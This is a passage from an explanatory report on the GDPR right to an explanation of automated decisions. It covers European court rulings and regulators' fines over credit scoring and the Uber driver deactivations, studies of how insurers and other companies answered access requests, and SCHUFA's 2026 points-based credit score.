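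The regulator's own procedure was faster. In August 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a consumer against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an energy supplier the consumer had applied to online. About a year later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) ordered the bureau to give a full explanation within four weeks. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the regulator also barred KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about this consumer for use in automated decisions without consent. Such a ban is a much bigger threat to a company than an order to explain itself better.

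Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then narrowed the right. A man had asked a credit bureau for his data in April 2021. Two years earlier, his score had been looked up by a mail-order company, which could check scores before letting customers pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority and the Federal Administrative Court decided that the bureau owed him an explanation because its scores were a decisive factor in how its clients treated customers. The bureau appealed, asking whether it owed an explanation merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision about him.

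In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held that a person has a right to be told the logic only if a specific automated decision had a legal effect on them or seriously affected them in some other way. The possibility of such an effect is not enough. The judges set aside the lower court's ruling because it had made no finding about what the mail-order company had decided. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had ruled the same way in December 2025 and now called this settled case law.

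This is a defensible reading of an article that refers to automated decisions under Article 22. National courts had disagreed about whether the right extends further, according to a survey by Metikoš and Ausloos that Mike cites. But this reading brings back part of the problem that SCHUFA was supposed to solve. The bureau again knows how it calculated the score, its client knows what was decided, and the applicant has to link the score to the decision before anyone must explain anything. An applicant who received a clear refusal letter naming the bureau, as CK more or less did, can do that, but someone whose checkout page offered fewer ways to pay without saying so may not notice that a decision was made. They can still demand their data, including the score, but they may get no explanation of how the bureau arrived at it.

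German courts have disagreed about who must prove the connection between a score and a decision. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held that if a company pays for a bureau's scores, one may presume that it relies on them unless somebody rebuts the presumption (LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025)). This puts the burden of proof on the side that knows how the scores are used. Three months later, in a case about stopping the scoring altogether, the higher regional court in Munich expected the claimant to show a specific decision that rested largely on the score (OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025)). The Austrian judges in effect agreed with Munich, holding that the sale of scores to clients could not replace a finding about the individual case.

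A company can also improve its answer while a case is under way. In December 2025, an Austrian court noted that a late answer can make an appeal pointless, in which case the court closes it without a decision (Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025)). The court did not do so in that case because the authority that had appealed argued that even the supplemented answer fell short. A private person without a lawyer might find that harder to argue.

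CK's case went back to Vienna. A court found in October 2019 that the firm had not told her enough, and it is not clear whether she has received an explanation since.

The CJEU also has to consider how serious a decision must be. An Austrian consumer association sued Universal Versand (case C-568/25; MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025)), an online retailer whose software, without human input, stopped some customers from paying by invoice or in instalments and left them with credit cards or PayPal. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules* lists the questions that the country's Supreme Court referred, including whether this restriction affects customers significantly, whether the automation is necessary for the contract, and who must prove that data such as age and address are suitable for judging credit risk. If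 the judges find that losing the option to pay by invoice is too minor, the man who wrote to the credit bureau in April 2021 may have no right to an explanation, even if he can prove that his score was the reason he lost that option.

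## What do companies send to people who ask?

Researchers have tested the right to an explanation by having customers send companies access requests that ask about automated decisions, then reading the replies. The most comprehensive of these studies is *Explaining automated decision-making: a multinational study* (Dexe, Franke, Söderlund and colleagues, 2022), in which customers of 26 insurers in five countries asked how the company had set the price of their home insurance.

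### Home insurers in five countries

Dexe and colleagues chose home insurance because insurers sell similar products and the data are not very sensitive, so volunteers would not mind sharing the replies. Most of the volunteers were colleagues or acquaintances. Each insurer received one request, from a real customer who cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and said that either formulas or a description would be enough. The customers did not mention the study, since an insurer that knew about it might have put more effort into its reply.

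| Country | Insurers asked | Share of the market | Never replied | Time to reply | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5 | 68% | 0 | 6 to 22 days | 45 to 661 |
| Finland | 4 | 72% | 1 | 4 to 23 days | Not reported |
| Netherlands | 4 | 45% | 0 | 4 to 44 days | 81 to 271 |
| Poland | 6 | 40–45% | 1 | Up to about six weeks | 78 to 301 |
| Sweden | 7 | 90–95% | 0 | 2 hours to 2.5 months | 50 to 600 |

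Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming anything that affected the price. The other 21 named at least one factor, most often the customer's address. Only four insurers explained how they used any of these factors. A Danish one, for example, wrote that it charges less in a neighbourhood with few burglaries.

Dexe and colleagues describe only two insurers, both Danish, that told customers which of their own data had gone into the price. Both also gave the exact price reductions they had applied. One listed entries such as "Number of people: 2" and "Roofing material: hard roof". A customer who sees that this insurer has the wrong roof on file can ask for a new price. The insurer gave no general account of its method, but a customer who can check her own data has less need of one.

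The researchers reprint a Swedish insurer's reply as representative. The insurer wrote that it used all the data it had, such as customers' address, age, household size and number of past claims. It explained that insurance spreads risk over many people, called this a "win-win situation", and declined to reveal its formulas. Like the invented lender, the insurer gave a list of factors, and it could have sent the same text to any of its customers.

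None of the 26 insurers gave an explicit counterfactual explanation, so no customer learned how much a change in their circumstances would have changed the price. The most useful answer may have come from a company not among the 26. One Polish volunteer could not complete the request because the company had trouble identifying the policyholder, but later learned by telephone that the premium was a percentage of the bank loan. The company did not say what the percentage was, which would have let the customer check the premium.

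The quality of the replies followed no obvious pattern. Large insurers did no better than small ones, and customer-owned insurers were no more open with their customers than other insurers. The Danish insurers seemed somewhat more forthcoming, but there were only five of them.

The seven Swedish replies had already appeared in *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, by Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020), so the two papers are not independent evidence. The earlier paper concluded that at least three of the seven replies probably came too late to meet the GDPR's ban on undue delay, while the later one counts only one as a clear breach.

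Sørum and Presthus (2020) used their access rights to question a different sample of 15 consumer companies, and none explained its algorithms or automated decisions, according to Dexe and colleagues. The two studies' results may differ partly because of how the requests were worded. Sørum and Presthus asked about several rights at once and afterwards advised consumers to be more specific. Dexe and colleagues followed that advice and asked only about automated decisions.

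### Did the insurers owe an explanation?

Dexe and colleagues could confidently identify only three insurers that had broken the GDPR. Two never replied, and a Swedish one took too long.

They were cautious because the firm duty to explain covers only Article 22 decisions, and setting the price of a home insurance policy may not affect the customer seriously enough to count as one. If it doesn't, the insurers that listed their pricing factors told customers more than the law required.

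The researchers had missed this difficulty when they wrote the request. They told insurers that the article should apply if the pricing was automated and used personal data, but left out the condition about significant effects. The original team had worked from the Swedish text of the GDPR, which lacks a comma and so seems to cover automated decisions in general. They noticed the narrower reading only when they began working with colleagues abroad. The Polish and Finnish texts also lean towards the broad reading, while the English text leans towards the narrow one. All language versions have equal force, so insurers in different countries could disagree in good faith about their obligations.

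Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since adopted the narrow reading, so Austrian insurers can refuse more easily now than those in the study could in 2021. The study therefore shows what companies write when it is unclear whether they have a duty to explain. A customer with a clear right to an explanation might get a better answer, although CK had that right and did not get one.

### A hundred organisations in Germany

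*Please understand we cannot provide further information* (Wulf and Seizov, 2022) covers a wider range of organisations. Wulf and Seizov wrote to 100 companies and public bodies that their team and colleagues already dealt with, including banks, airlines, online shops and tax offices. They asked how each one used artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions in those dealings.

The typical organisation took 12 days to give a final answer, and the slowest took 112. In 15 cases the researchers had to exchange four to eight messages before getting one, often because the company had ignored the question about automation. Only 46 replies addressed the points the researchers had raised. Another 22 were general data protection responses that mentioned the subject, and 32 organisations copied out their privacy policy or pointed to it.

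Wulf and Seizov also compared each reply with the organisation's published privacy policy. In 66 cases the reply contained no more detail than the policy, and in 35 of those it contained less. One online shop's reply contradicted its privacy policy about how much the shop automated.

The researchers judged that 18 organisations explained their automated processing fully, 45 explained it partly, and six were too vague to interpret. The other 31 said they did no automated processing. The researchers nevertheless rated 57 of the 100 replies as clear and sufficient under the GDPR, a standard they considered lax. They made that assessment before the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain.

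The 31 denials are hard to assess from outside. Airlines run similar businesses, but British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, Finnair said it sorted customers into segments by their travel history, and Ryanair described software that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced. Wulf and Seizov suspected that many companies do more than they report. They could check only the use of cookies, which were on every company's website. Only 55% of the companies that admitted to automated processing mentioned them. This is weak evidence of concealment, because a company can reasonably think that a cookie does not decide anything. But it does show that companies interpreted the question very differently.

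The replies about credit checks are the closest to CK's situation. Twenty-two companies said they checked customers' creditworthiness automatically, and most added only that they could not give details. An online bank wrote that its check rested on a "mathematically and statistically recognized procedure". Lufthansa, which screens customers' payment methods, wrote that for security reasons it "understandably" could not describe the logic.

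The optician Mister Spex gave the best explanation. It said that it ran the check only on customers who wanted to pay by invoice or bank transfer. It also said that a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for estimating a probability) used their address and past payments to predict payment problems, and that it compared them with similar customers. A customer could learn that paying bills on time would help. But the reply described only how the system worked in general, so a rejected customer could not tell whether their address or their past payments had counted against them.

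Wulf and Seizov also surveyed 835 British people and found that few had tried to use the right. Thirteen per cent did not know they could ask how a company processed their data, and 77% had never felt the need. Of the remaining 10%, about seven in ten were satisfied with the reply. The researchers' own verdict was much harsher. Some of these people had not asked about automation, and an ordinary request for data is easier to satisfy. The placebo experiments also suggest that people rate empty explanations highly when they cannot test them.

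### Two customers of the same insurer

The studies of insurers and German organisations don't compare replies to different customers of the same company, which makes it harder to tell a reason from a standard answer. Dexe and colleagues sent each insurer only one request, to avoid alerting the company with several identical letters. They therefore could not check whether the insurer would have written the same thing to somebody else.

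For *Evaluating GDPR right to information implementation in automated insurance decisions* (2025), Jakobi, Arslan and Harms watched 12 people send requests to 11 German household insurers in spring 2021 and went through the replies with them. Two of the 12 had the same insurer but received different answers, signed by four employees in total.

One of these customers got only a list of factors, while the other got a description of the calculation. The insurer multiplies a risk contribution for each insured risk, which depends on the area, by the living space, then subtracts any discounts and adds tax. The second customer could almost work out the premium, but the insurer didn't give the values for the area or the customer's own figures. Neither reply depended on the customer's data, so the differences probably came from the employees who wrote the replies.

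Another insurer sent the best reply in the study. It listed all the information it had used and gave figures and percentages for some of it. The customer could see which factors mattered most and think about what to change, and could in principle have compared the insurer with its competitors.

### Ways of not answering

Most of the unhelpful replies in these studies fall into a few types. In one type, the company denies that it made a decision. A Finnish insurer wrote that "pricing is not a decision, but an offer of the price", and said that it used automated decisions only to accept customers and to settle claims. This distinction is arguably consistent with Article 22, since being refused insurance is more serious than being quoted a price. The insurer then named the size and location of the home as major factors.

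Some online services have made a related argument, that they need not fully explain their processing because it has no legal or similarly significant effect. Firingou, a lawyer who describes her thesis research on the website of the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, asked Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, Spotify and Netflix how they chose recommendations and targeted advertisements. She received generic, fragmentary and misleading information, and some of the companies used this argument to refuse a full explanation. Firingou considers it invalid. The companies are probably right about film recommendations, but their argument is weaker for a service that decides which job advertisements people see.

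Other companies accept that there was a decision but deny that software made it. A Polish insurer said its system had an "auxiliary, not a decisive, function", and a Finnish one said an insurance officer took part in the calculation and made the final decision. The customer cannot find out whether the officer ever changes a price. A Danish insurer also denied making automated decisions but gave one of the fullest explanations in the study, so a denial does not always mean the company wants to avoid the question.

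Secrecy is the most familiar reason for refusing to explain. A Polish insurer wrote that its premiums followed the current tariff and that the details of the tariff were secret. A Danish insurer called its formulas trade secrets and cited Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not mention trade secrets. Dexe and colleagues were surprised to find that insurers that cited secrecy were not always less open than the rest. Some withheld only the formula and explained much else, which is much easier to defend than refusing to explain anything.

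Many companies referred people to other documents. Two of the Danish insurers attached data protection policies of 10 and 20 pages. In the German study, the gaming platform Steam referred the researchers to a privacy policy that did not mention automated decisions, and did so again when they asked a second time. One of the household insurers referred its customer to Article 10 of the German insurance industry's code of conduct. She had to find the code herself, and Jakobi and colleagues note that the relevant information was in Article 13.

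Some companies did not answer the question they were asked. One household insurer sent a consent form for advertising. Another sent all the personal data it held, including the name of the adviser who had sold the policy, but did not say whether it made automated decisions.

Finally, some companies did not reply. One German customer waited two months for an insurer to respond, then telephoned and learned that no employee checked the email address the insurer had published for data protection requests. The customer wrote again to the main address but had heard nothing by the end of the study.

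A refusal can be easier to challenge than a vague answer. If a company says its formula is a trade secret, the person who asked knows that it is withholding something and can complain to the supervisory authority, which can now demand to see the formula. People who receive a vague page about risk and fairness may not realise that anything is missing.

### What regulators and campaigners have counted

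For *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) surveyed the supervisory authorities that handle complaints about access requests in 30 European countries. Of the 21 that replied, nine did not answer the question about what companies provide in practice, because they had no information or nothing conclusive.

Ten authorities answered whether companies describe how their algorithms work, and seven said that companies do not. No authority said that companies hand over their code. Seven of 12 said that companies tell people which category or profile they have put them in. This is more encouraging, because someone who learns that a company has classed them as high-risk has a specific statement to dispute, even without knowing the reason for it.

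These percentages rest on very few answers. The authorities' meaning is also not always clear, since Custers and Heijne sometimes treat the replies as reports of what companies do and sometimes as opinions about what the law requires. They generally conclude that authorities think companies should provide most of these kinds of information, and that companies rarely or never do. They also found that none of the 30 countries had issued guidance specifically on Article 15(1)(h), so companies had little guidance beyond the text of the regulation.

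Larger surveys of access requests in general give mixed results. In 2024, 30 data protection authorities sent a questionnaire to companies and public bodies, and 1,185 replied. About two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high, according to the *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), a report by the EDPB, the board that brings the EU's authorities together. But one problem they listed was that organisations did not tailor the information to the person asking.

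*Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, is much less positive. It reviews 121 access requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, counting at most two complaints per company. Only 16.5% of the requests received a reply that noyb considered satisfactory. Another 53.7% received incomplete replies, and almost 30% went unanswered.

Both figures are probably skewed. The organisations in the authorities' survey described their own conduct, and a company that ignores access requests is unlikely to report this to its regulator. The requests in noyb's sample came from legal disputes, which usually start because a company has answered badly. The group also published its figures while campaigning against a proposal to restrict the right of access. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two, and neither figure measures how often companies explain an automated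 decision.

### Small samples and old replies

The studies of actual replies are good evidence that standard answers are common, because researchers found them in several countries and many industries. The studies cannot be used to estimate how common these answers are, partly because researchers mostly wrote to companies that they or their friends already used. In the five-country study, each researcher also classified the replies written in their own language without showing them to the whole team, so the counts depend on several people's separate judgements.

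The volunteers' letters were better than most customers could write. They cited the right article and asked a precise question. One participant in Jakobi and colleagues' study expected the insurer to make more effort for this reason, so ordinary customers may get worse answers. But a formal letter may also end up with a lawyer, who will disclose less than a helpful employee would.

A more serious limitation is that hardly any of the volunteers had lost anything from the decisions they asked about. The insurers had accepted them as customers, and the online services had only recommended films or shown them advertisements. A company has less to explain to these people than to someone whose loan it has refused. Replies to refused applicants become public mainly through court cases such as CK's, which are unrepresentative because people who receive a good explanation rarely sue over it.

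Before there were any replies under the GDPR to study, Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) recommended comparing replies, arguing that people can judge a reply better when they see what others received. In *Collectively exercising the right of access*, seven people sent 106 requests under the older Dutch law, some of them to the same organisations. About 80% eventually got an answer. Their requests did not ask about the logic of automated decisions, however, and later researchers who did ask have mostly sent one request per company, which leaves few replies from the same company to compare.

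Nearly all the evidence also predates the CJEU's February 2025 ruling. No published study appears to have collected new replies since then. Jakobi and colleagues' article came out in April 2025, but the replies it studied were four years old. The count by noyb runs into 2026 but does not separate recent requests from earlier ones.

Other recent research on the right of access looks at copies of data. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares what major online services sent in 2018 and 2023, and found that Amazon and Apple had left data out of their earlier replies. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) examines the data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube let users download. Users in that study wanted a clear explanation of how and why the platforms collected each piece of information. Nobody has measured whether companies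 now give better reasons for their automated decisions.

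## What have regulators and courts done about inadequate answers?

In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain why its software had rejected a man's credit card application. The software gave no specific reason. The man had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income, so he doubted the result and asked the bank to explain it. The bank sent him general remarks about its scoring method but would not tell him why it considered his credit poor.

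The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit described the case in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, without naming the bank. The entry *Deutsche Kreditbank* in GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, identifies the bank.

### Refused credit card applicants

According to the Berlin authority, a bank must tell a refused applicant the decisive reasons, including the specific data it used, the factors behind the decision, and the criteria for refusal as they applied to that person. In this case, the man had entered his income and occupation himself, but the bank had also used information from outside sources. He could not tell from the bank's reply whether the problem lay in his own entries or in something another company had supplied.

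A list of factors like the invented lender's would not meet this standard, but a letter giving the principal reasons and the data behind them probably would. The authority did not ask for the formula or a counterfactual explanation.

The authority also did not object to the bank letting software decide. It relied on the safeguards that apply when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, so it penalised the bank for its poor explanation, not for the automation. It wrote, in the wording of Recital 71, that people are entitled to an explanation of the decision reached. The CJEU took the same view almost two years later.

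The authority counted two things against the bank when setting the fine. The bank had a high turnover, and it had deliberately designed its application and answering process this way. The vague answer was evidently company policy rather than one employee's choice of words. The authority reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach, had already changed its processes and promised further improvements. The bank accepted the fine and has paid it, according to dpa's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024).

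Hamburg's case was similar but involved several customers. A financial company's software had refused their credit card applications although their credit was good, and the company did not explain the refusals adequately when they asked. The city's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, announced a fine of 492,000 euros in September 2025, in HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine, which was considerably lower because it had worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. Fuchs said that companies whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. His announcement did not quote the inadequate answers or describe what a good one would have contained, so other companies can learn less from it than from the Berlin report.

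A company that gives people only generic text can also lose its legal basis for using their data. In September 2021 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined CaixaBank's payments and consumer credit arm three million euros for breaching Article 6(1) of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The company had relied on its customers' consent to profile them for commercial purposes. But it gave them only generic information about the different kinds of profiling, so they could not know exactly what they were agreeing to, according to the European Data Protection Board's *AEPD fine of EUR 3,000,000 to CAIXABANK PAYMENTS & CONSUMER EFC, EP*. They also could not choose separately for each purpose. The authority gave the company six months to comply, and the company asked it to reconsider.

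The Spanish case suggests a risk for companies that rely on the consent exception in Article 22. If a customer agrees to automated decisions based on a vague description, the consent may be invalid, and then the company should not have let software decide. The case is not direct evidence about explanations of decisions, because no one in it was asking why a company had refused them.

### Drivers who sued Uber and Ola

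Drivers who find work through an app can lose their income when the company blocks their account. In 2020, drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, went to court in the Netherlands with the support of a British drivers' union. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in three cases.

In one case, Uber had accused drivers of fraud and removed them from the platform. The drivers wanted to know what they had supposedly done and how Uber had reached its conclusion. Uber replied that software had only flagged them and that a team of employees had made the decisions, in which case Article 22 would not apply. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

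The appeal judges concluded that Uber's human review was little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what its employees did when they reviewed a case or what qualified them to judge it, and the employees had not spoken to the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and Uber had to explain them.

Customers of the Polish and Finnish insurers could not check whether an employee was really involved, but a company whose review is real can easily produce evidence of it. The Amsterdam judges expected Uber to produce such evidence. If every court took this approach, a company could no longer avoid explaining a decision by saying that an unnamed officer had approved it.

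In the other two cases, drivers asked for their data and an explanation of the systems that managed their work. Uber's systems included those that matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and used profiles of drivers' earnings when allocating rides. The court held that several of these systems made automated decisions with significant effects on drivers, and ordered the companies to disclose the main factors in those decisions and the part they played. Both companies had claimed trade secrecy, but the court found that this did not justify withholding the information from people whose livelihood depended on it.

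The rulings went further than the CJEU's later judgment in one respect, because they applied the right to an explanation to small, repeated decisions. Losing one ride costs a driver very little, but the same system allocates every ride. An insurer that calls its price "an offer" would find it harder to convince these judges that pricing is never a decision.

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court examined what Uber had told three of the drivers it had removed, and found that one had received enough information about why the company's system had flagged him but the other two had not. The penalties of 4,000 euros a day for non-compliance had by then reached 584,000 euros, more than either German fine. The ruling did not cover Ola, or Uber's account of how it set fares and allocated rides.

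### The 825 million euro fine

French drivers complained to a regulator instead. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, which passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The complaint came from 171 drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

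Uber's systems tracked people's driving and their customer ratings (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). If the software flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily blocked the driver's account. Low ratings also led to a temporary block, and persistently low ratings led to a permanent one. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions, according to the French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that Uber had deactivated drivers without warning and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

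The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by letting software alone make decisions that stopped people from earning, and Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. It announced a single penalty for both breaches, so it is unclear how much was for the missing information.

Article 13 notices come before any decision, so even the second breach was about describing the system in advance. The largest fine connected with automated decisions therefore gives very little guidance on what Uber should have written to a driver after blocking him. The Berlin fine, less than a two-thousandth of the size, is much more useful to a company working out how to write an explanation.

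The Dutch authority had already fined Uber three times. One of those fines, €10 million in December 2023, arose from the same French complaint and was for failing to inform drivers. Uber had not told them in detail how long it kept their data or which countries outside the European Economic Area it sent the data to, and had made it needlessly complicated for them to access their data (Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*). These failures made it harder for drivers to investigate why they had been blocked, but none of them concerned the reasons for blocking a driver.

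Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed against the 2026 fine. How it stopped them may affect how much it must explain to drivers, because a company can comply with Article 22 by having employees make the decisions. That may well produce fairer results, but the firm duty to explain would no longer apply, so a company with a genuine reviewer may owe the driver less information than before. A separate EU law on platform work partly closes this gap.

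### Why so few cases reach the question of content

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It groups the disputes into those about the scope of the right, the content of an explanation, and the balance between the right and other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos expect the AI Act's right to an explanation to raise similar problems.

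In practice, courts and regulators first decide whether the duty to explain applies. If a court finds no automated decision, or no serious effect, it has no reason to assess the explanation. The Berlin authority could discuss the explanation's content in detail because software had plainly refused the man on its own. In Amsterdam, the drivers had to spend years establishing that Uber's decisions were automated. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court never assessed the quality of the credit bureau's answer, because nobody had established what the mail-order company decided.

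OLG München held in July 2025 that a claimant who seeks a declaration that automated scoring is unlawful in general must make clear whether this refers to particular past scores or to all future ones. Even a successful claim may not be worth the cost. The Bayreuth court that presumed companies rely on the scores they buy awarded the claimant 3,000 euros in damages, but it dismissed part of her claim and ordered her to pay three quarters of the costs.

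Published penalties suggest that regulators seldom act on inadequate explanations. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded 15 fine proceedings in the first nine months of 2025. Its announcement mentions one about automated decisions and seven about public employees or hospital staff who had looked up other people's data without a work-related reason. Berlin's authority had imposed 32 fines on police officers for similar searches by the time of its 2023 report. The same report describes one fine for failing to explain an automated refusal.

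These figures cover only fines, and an authority may settle many complaints without a fine. Still, complaints are probably also rare, since Wulf and Seizov's survey suggests that few people ask companies about their data.

The cases that do go ahead can take a very long time:

| Case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian credit bureau that denied making automated decisions | Bureau's reply, November 2018 | Court order to explain, May 2025 | About six and a half years |
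| French Uber drivers | Complaint, 2020 | Fine, August 2026; appeal pending | About six years |
| Drivers removed by Uber, Amsterdam | Court claim, 2020 | Appeal ruling, April 2023; penalties, October 2023 | About three years |
| KSV1870, Austria | Complaint, August 2024 | Regulator's order to explain, 2025 | About a year |

Future cases may take less time, because the first was slow partly because the Austrian court waited for the CJEU, and the fastest began when the law was becoming clearer. But even a year is too long for most uses of an explanation. By then, a refused loan applicant will usually have borrowed elsewhere or gone without, and a driver who has lost an account needs to know within days whether the company has confused him with somebody else.

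### Did the explanations improve?

A fine punishes the company and may deter others, but the money goes to the state and the person who complained may still have no explanation. An order to answer, like the one against KSV1870, is a more direct way to get that person an explanation, and the Amsterdam court attached a daily penalty to its order. Neither the Berlin report nor the Hamburg announcement mentions whether the refused applicants learned why the software rejected them.

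Both German companies changed their procedures before the authorities set the fines. This is some evidence that enforcement works, partly because companies hope for a lower fine. It is weaker evidence that customers now get real reasons, because a bank can answer faster, train its staff and rewrite its letters, and still send every refused applicant the same paragraph. To find out, somebody would have to compare letters sent to several refused applicants before and after the change, and neither authority reported doing this.

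The best follow-up evidence comes from Amsterdam, where judges reviewed the explanations Uber gave three drivers after losing to them in court. One driver had received an adequate explanation, which he probably would not have got without suing. After six months, the other two still had not, despite a court order and a growing penalty. Three people are too few to generalise from, and cases in which a company complies do not return to court. But the ruling shows that when a court orders a company to explain a decision, someone needs to check the explanation.

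The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue. This will let regulators check more widely without waiting for complaints, which is useful because rejected job applicants may not know that software screened them. If the authorities rely on a questionnaire again, as in 2024, they will learn what employers believe they tell applicants. They would learn more by asking each employer for the last twenty explanations it sent and checking whether they differ.

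## What changed when the German credit bureau SCHUFA simplified its score?

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves from a published table of points. SCHUFA thus changed the model itself, whereas the companies that regulators fined in Berlin and Hamburg changed how they handled questions from refused customers.

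### From percentages to points

SCHUFA's six previous scores dated from 2016, one each for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications companies, retailers, and mail-order and online shops. They drew on about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA assigned each person to statistical groups of people whose data had looked similar in the past and expressed the result as a percentage.

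Consumers usually saw another figure, the "basic score", which SCHUFA had offered since 2008 as a general guide. Companies did not see it, according to a Handelsblatt report reprinted by the trade association BIIA. A consumer with a good basic score could therefore be refused because of a different score.

The new score is the sum of the points given for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. According to SCHUFA, consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time. Consumers can look it up in a free online account.

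The table below applies the criteria to a hypothetical woman who moved to another city for work eight months ago. She opened a second current account there seven months ago and got her first credit card four months ago. Most of the points come from SCHUFA's own pages, and the rest come from Miller's *SCHUFA 2026 update* and Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

| Criterion | Maximum | Her situation | Her points | Source |
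|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None | 264 | SCHUFA |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | Two | 44 | SCHUFA |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | Two | 71 | SCHUFA |
| Time at current address | 94 | Eight months | 6 | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | Four months | 0 | SCHUFA |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | Four years | 23 | SCHUFA |
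| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | None | 66 | Expatica |
| Remaining term of loans | 61 | No current loan | 61 | Expatica |
| Property loan or guarantee | 55 | None | 0 | SCHUFA |
| Identity check | 38 | Done | 38 | SCHUFA |
| Most recent credit line | 36 | Full points assumed | 36 | Miller |
| Credit status | 19 | One instalment loan, repaid | 19 | SCHUFA |
| Total | 999 | | 628 | |

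SCHUFA also publishes how it awards points within each criterion. One bank enquiry in the past year earns 82 points, and none earns 117. Several enquiries within 28 days count as one. A person who has settled a default gets 100 points for that criterion, rising to 152 after two years. If someone has an unpaid default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company asking for it only that the default exists.

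The woman can see from this how to raise her score. If she makes no new applications for a year, both kinds of enquiry will drop out and her card will start to add points. She will then have at least 752 points, plus whatever she gains for staying at her address. The top band starts at 776, according to Expatica.

She can also see how much the credit card lowered her score. She lost the 24 points that people without a card get, and another 38 for the extra enquiry. Even after a year, she will get only 23 points for the card.

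An explanation like this is specific to her, and it is faithful because the points it lists are the ones the model adds up to produce her score. The Austrian firm's explanation of "equal weighting" gave CK no numbers to add up.

### Did the law cause the change?

SCHUFA gives other reasons for simplifying the score. It says that small loans had become more common since 2016 and more people were using comparison websites, and that people wanted transparency and control over their data. Under the old scores, each credit card enquiry through a comparison site triggered a separate SCHUFA enquiry. SCHUFA says enquiries have a weight of about 20% in the new score, down from 40% in the old bank score. This fits the table, where the two kinds of enquiry account for 216 of the 999 points.

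Changed shopping habits are a good reason to update a score, but SCHUFA could have made that update and kept the score secret. Huertas is sceptical of SCHUFA's description of the reforms as voluntary, arguing that the CJEU's rulings in OQ's case (2023) and CK's case (2025) had made the old approach untenable.

The dates only partly support him. Basic Thinking (2022) reported that SCHUFA had begun a transparency campaign in October 2022, more than a year before the first ruling, because of persistent criticism. The campaign included a new logo and an online score simulator, which the article described as superficial. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, the city's consumer advice centre, attributes the simulator to the 2023 ruling, which came later. However, OQ's case had been before the CJEU since 2021, so SCHUFA already had reason to worry about the outcome.

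The 2025 ruling came too late to have prompted the new score. Companies could test and use the score two months later, in April 2025, and designing it must have taken longer than that. The 2023 ruling is a more plausible cause. Since 20 November 2026, a new section of Germany's data protection act has required SCHUFA to disclose the strongest influences on its score (Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*). That section took effect eight months after the launch, though parliament had debated a draft in 2024.

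Neither ruling required SCHUFA to simplify its model, publish the points, or show companies and consumers the same number. It could have kept its old scores and written better individual explanations. Huertas mentions other credit bureaus that have not made comparable reforms, although the same rulings bind them. The law probably made secrecy riskier for a company already under public pressure, but it does not on its own explain why SCHUFA chose this reform.

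Disputes about SCHUFA's explanations have continued since the launch. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside judgments in four cases about whether SCHUFA had adequately explained its scoring, and a court in Dresden must rehear them, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

### Is the simpler score as accurate?

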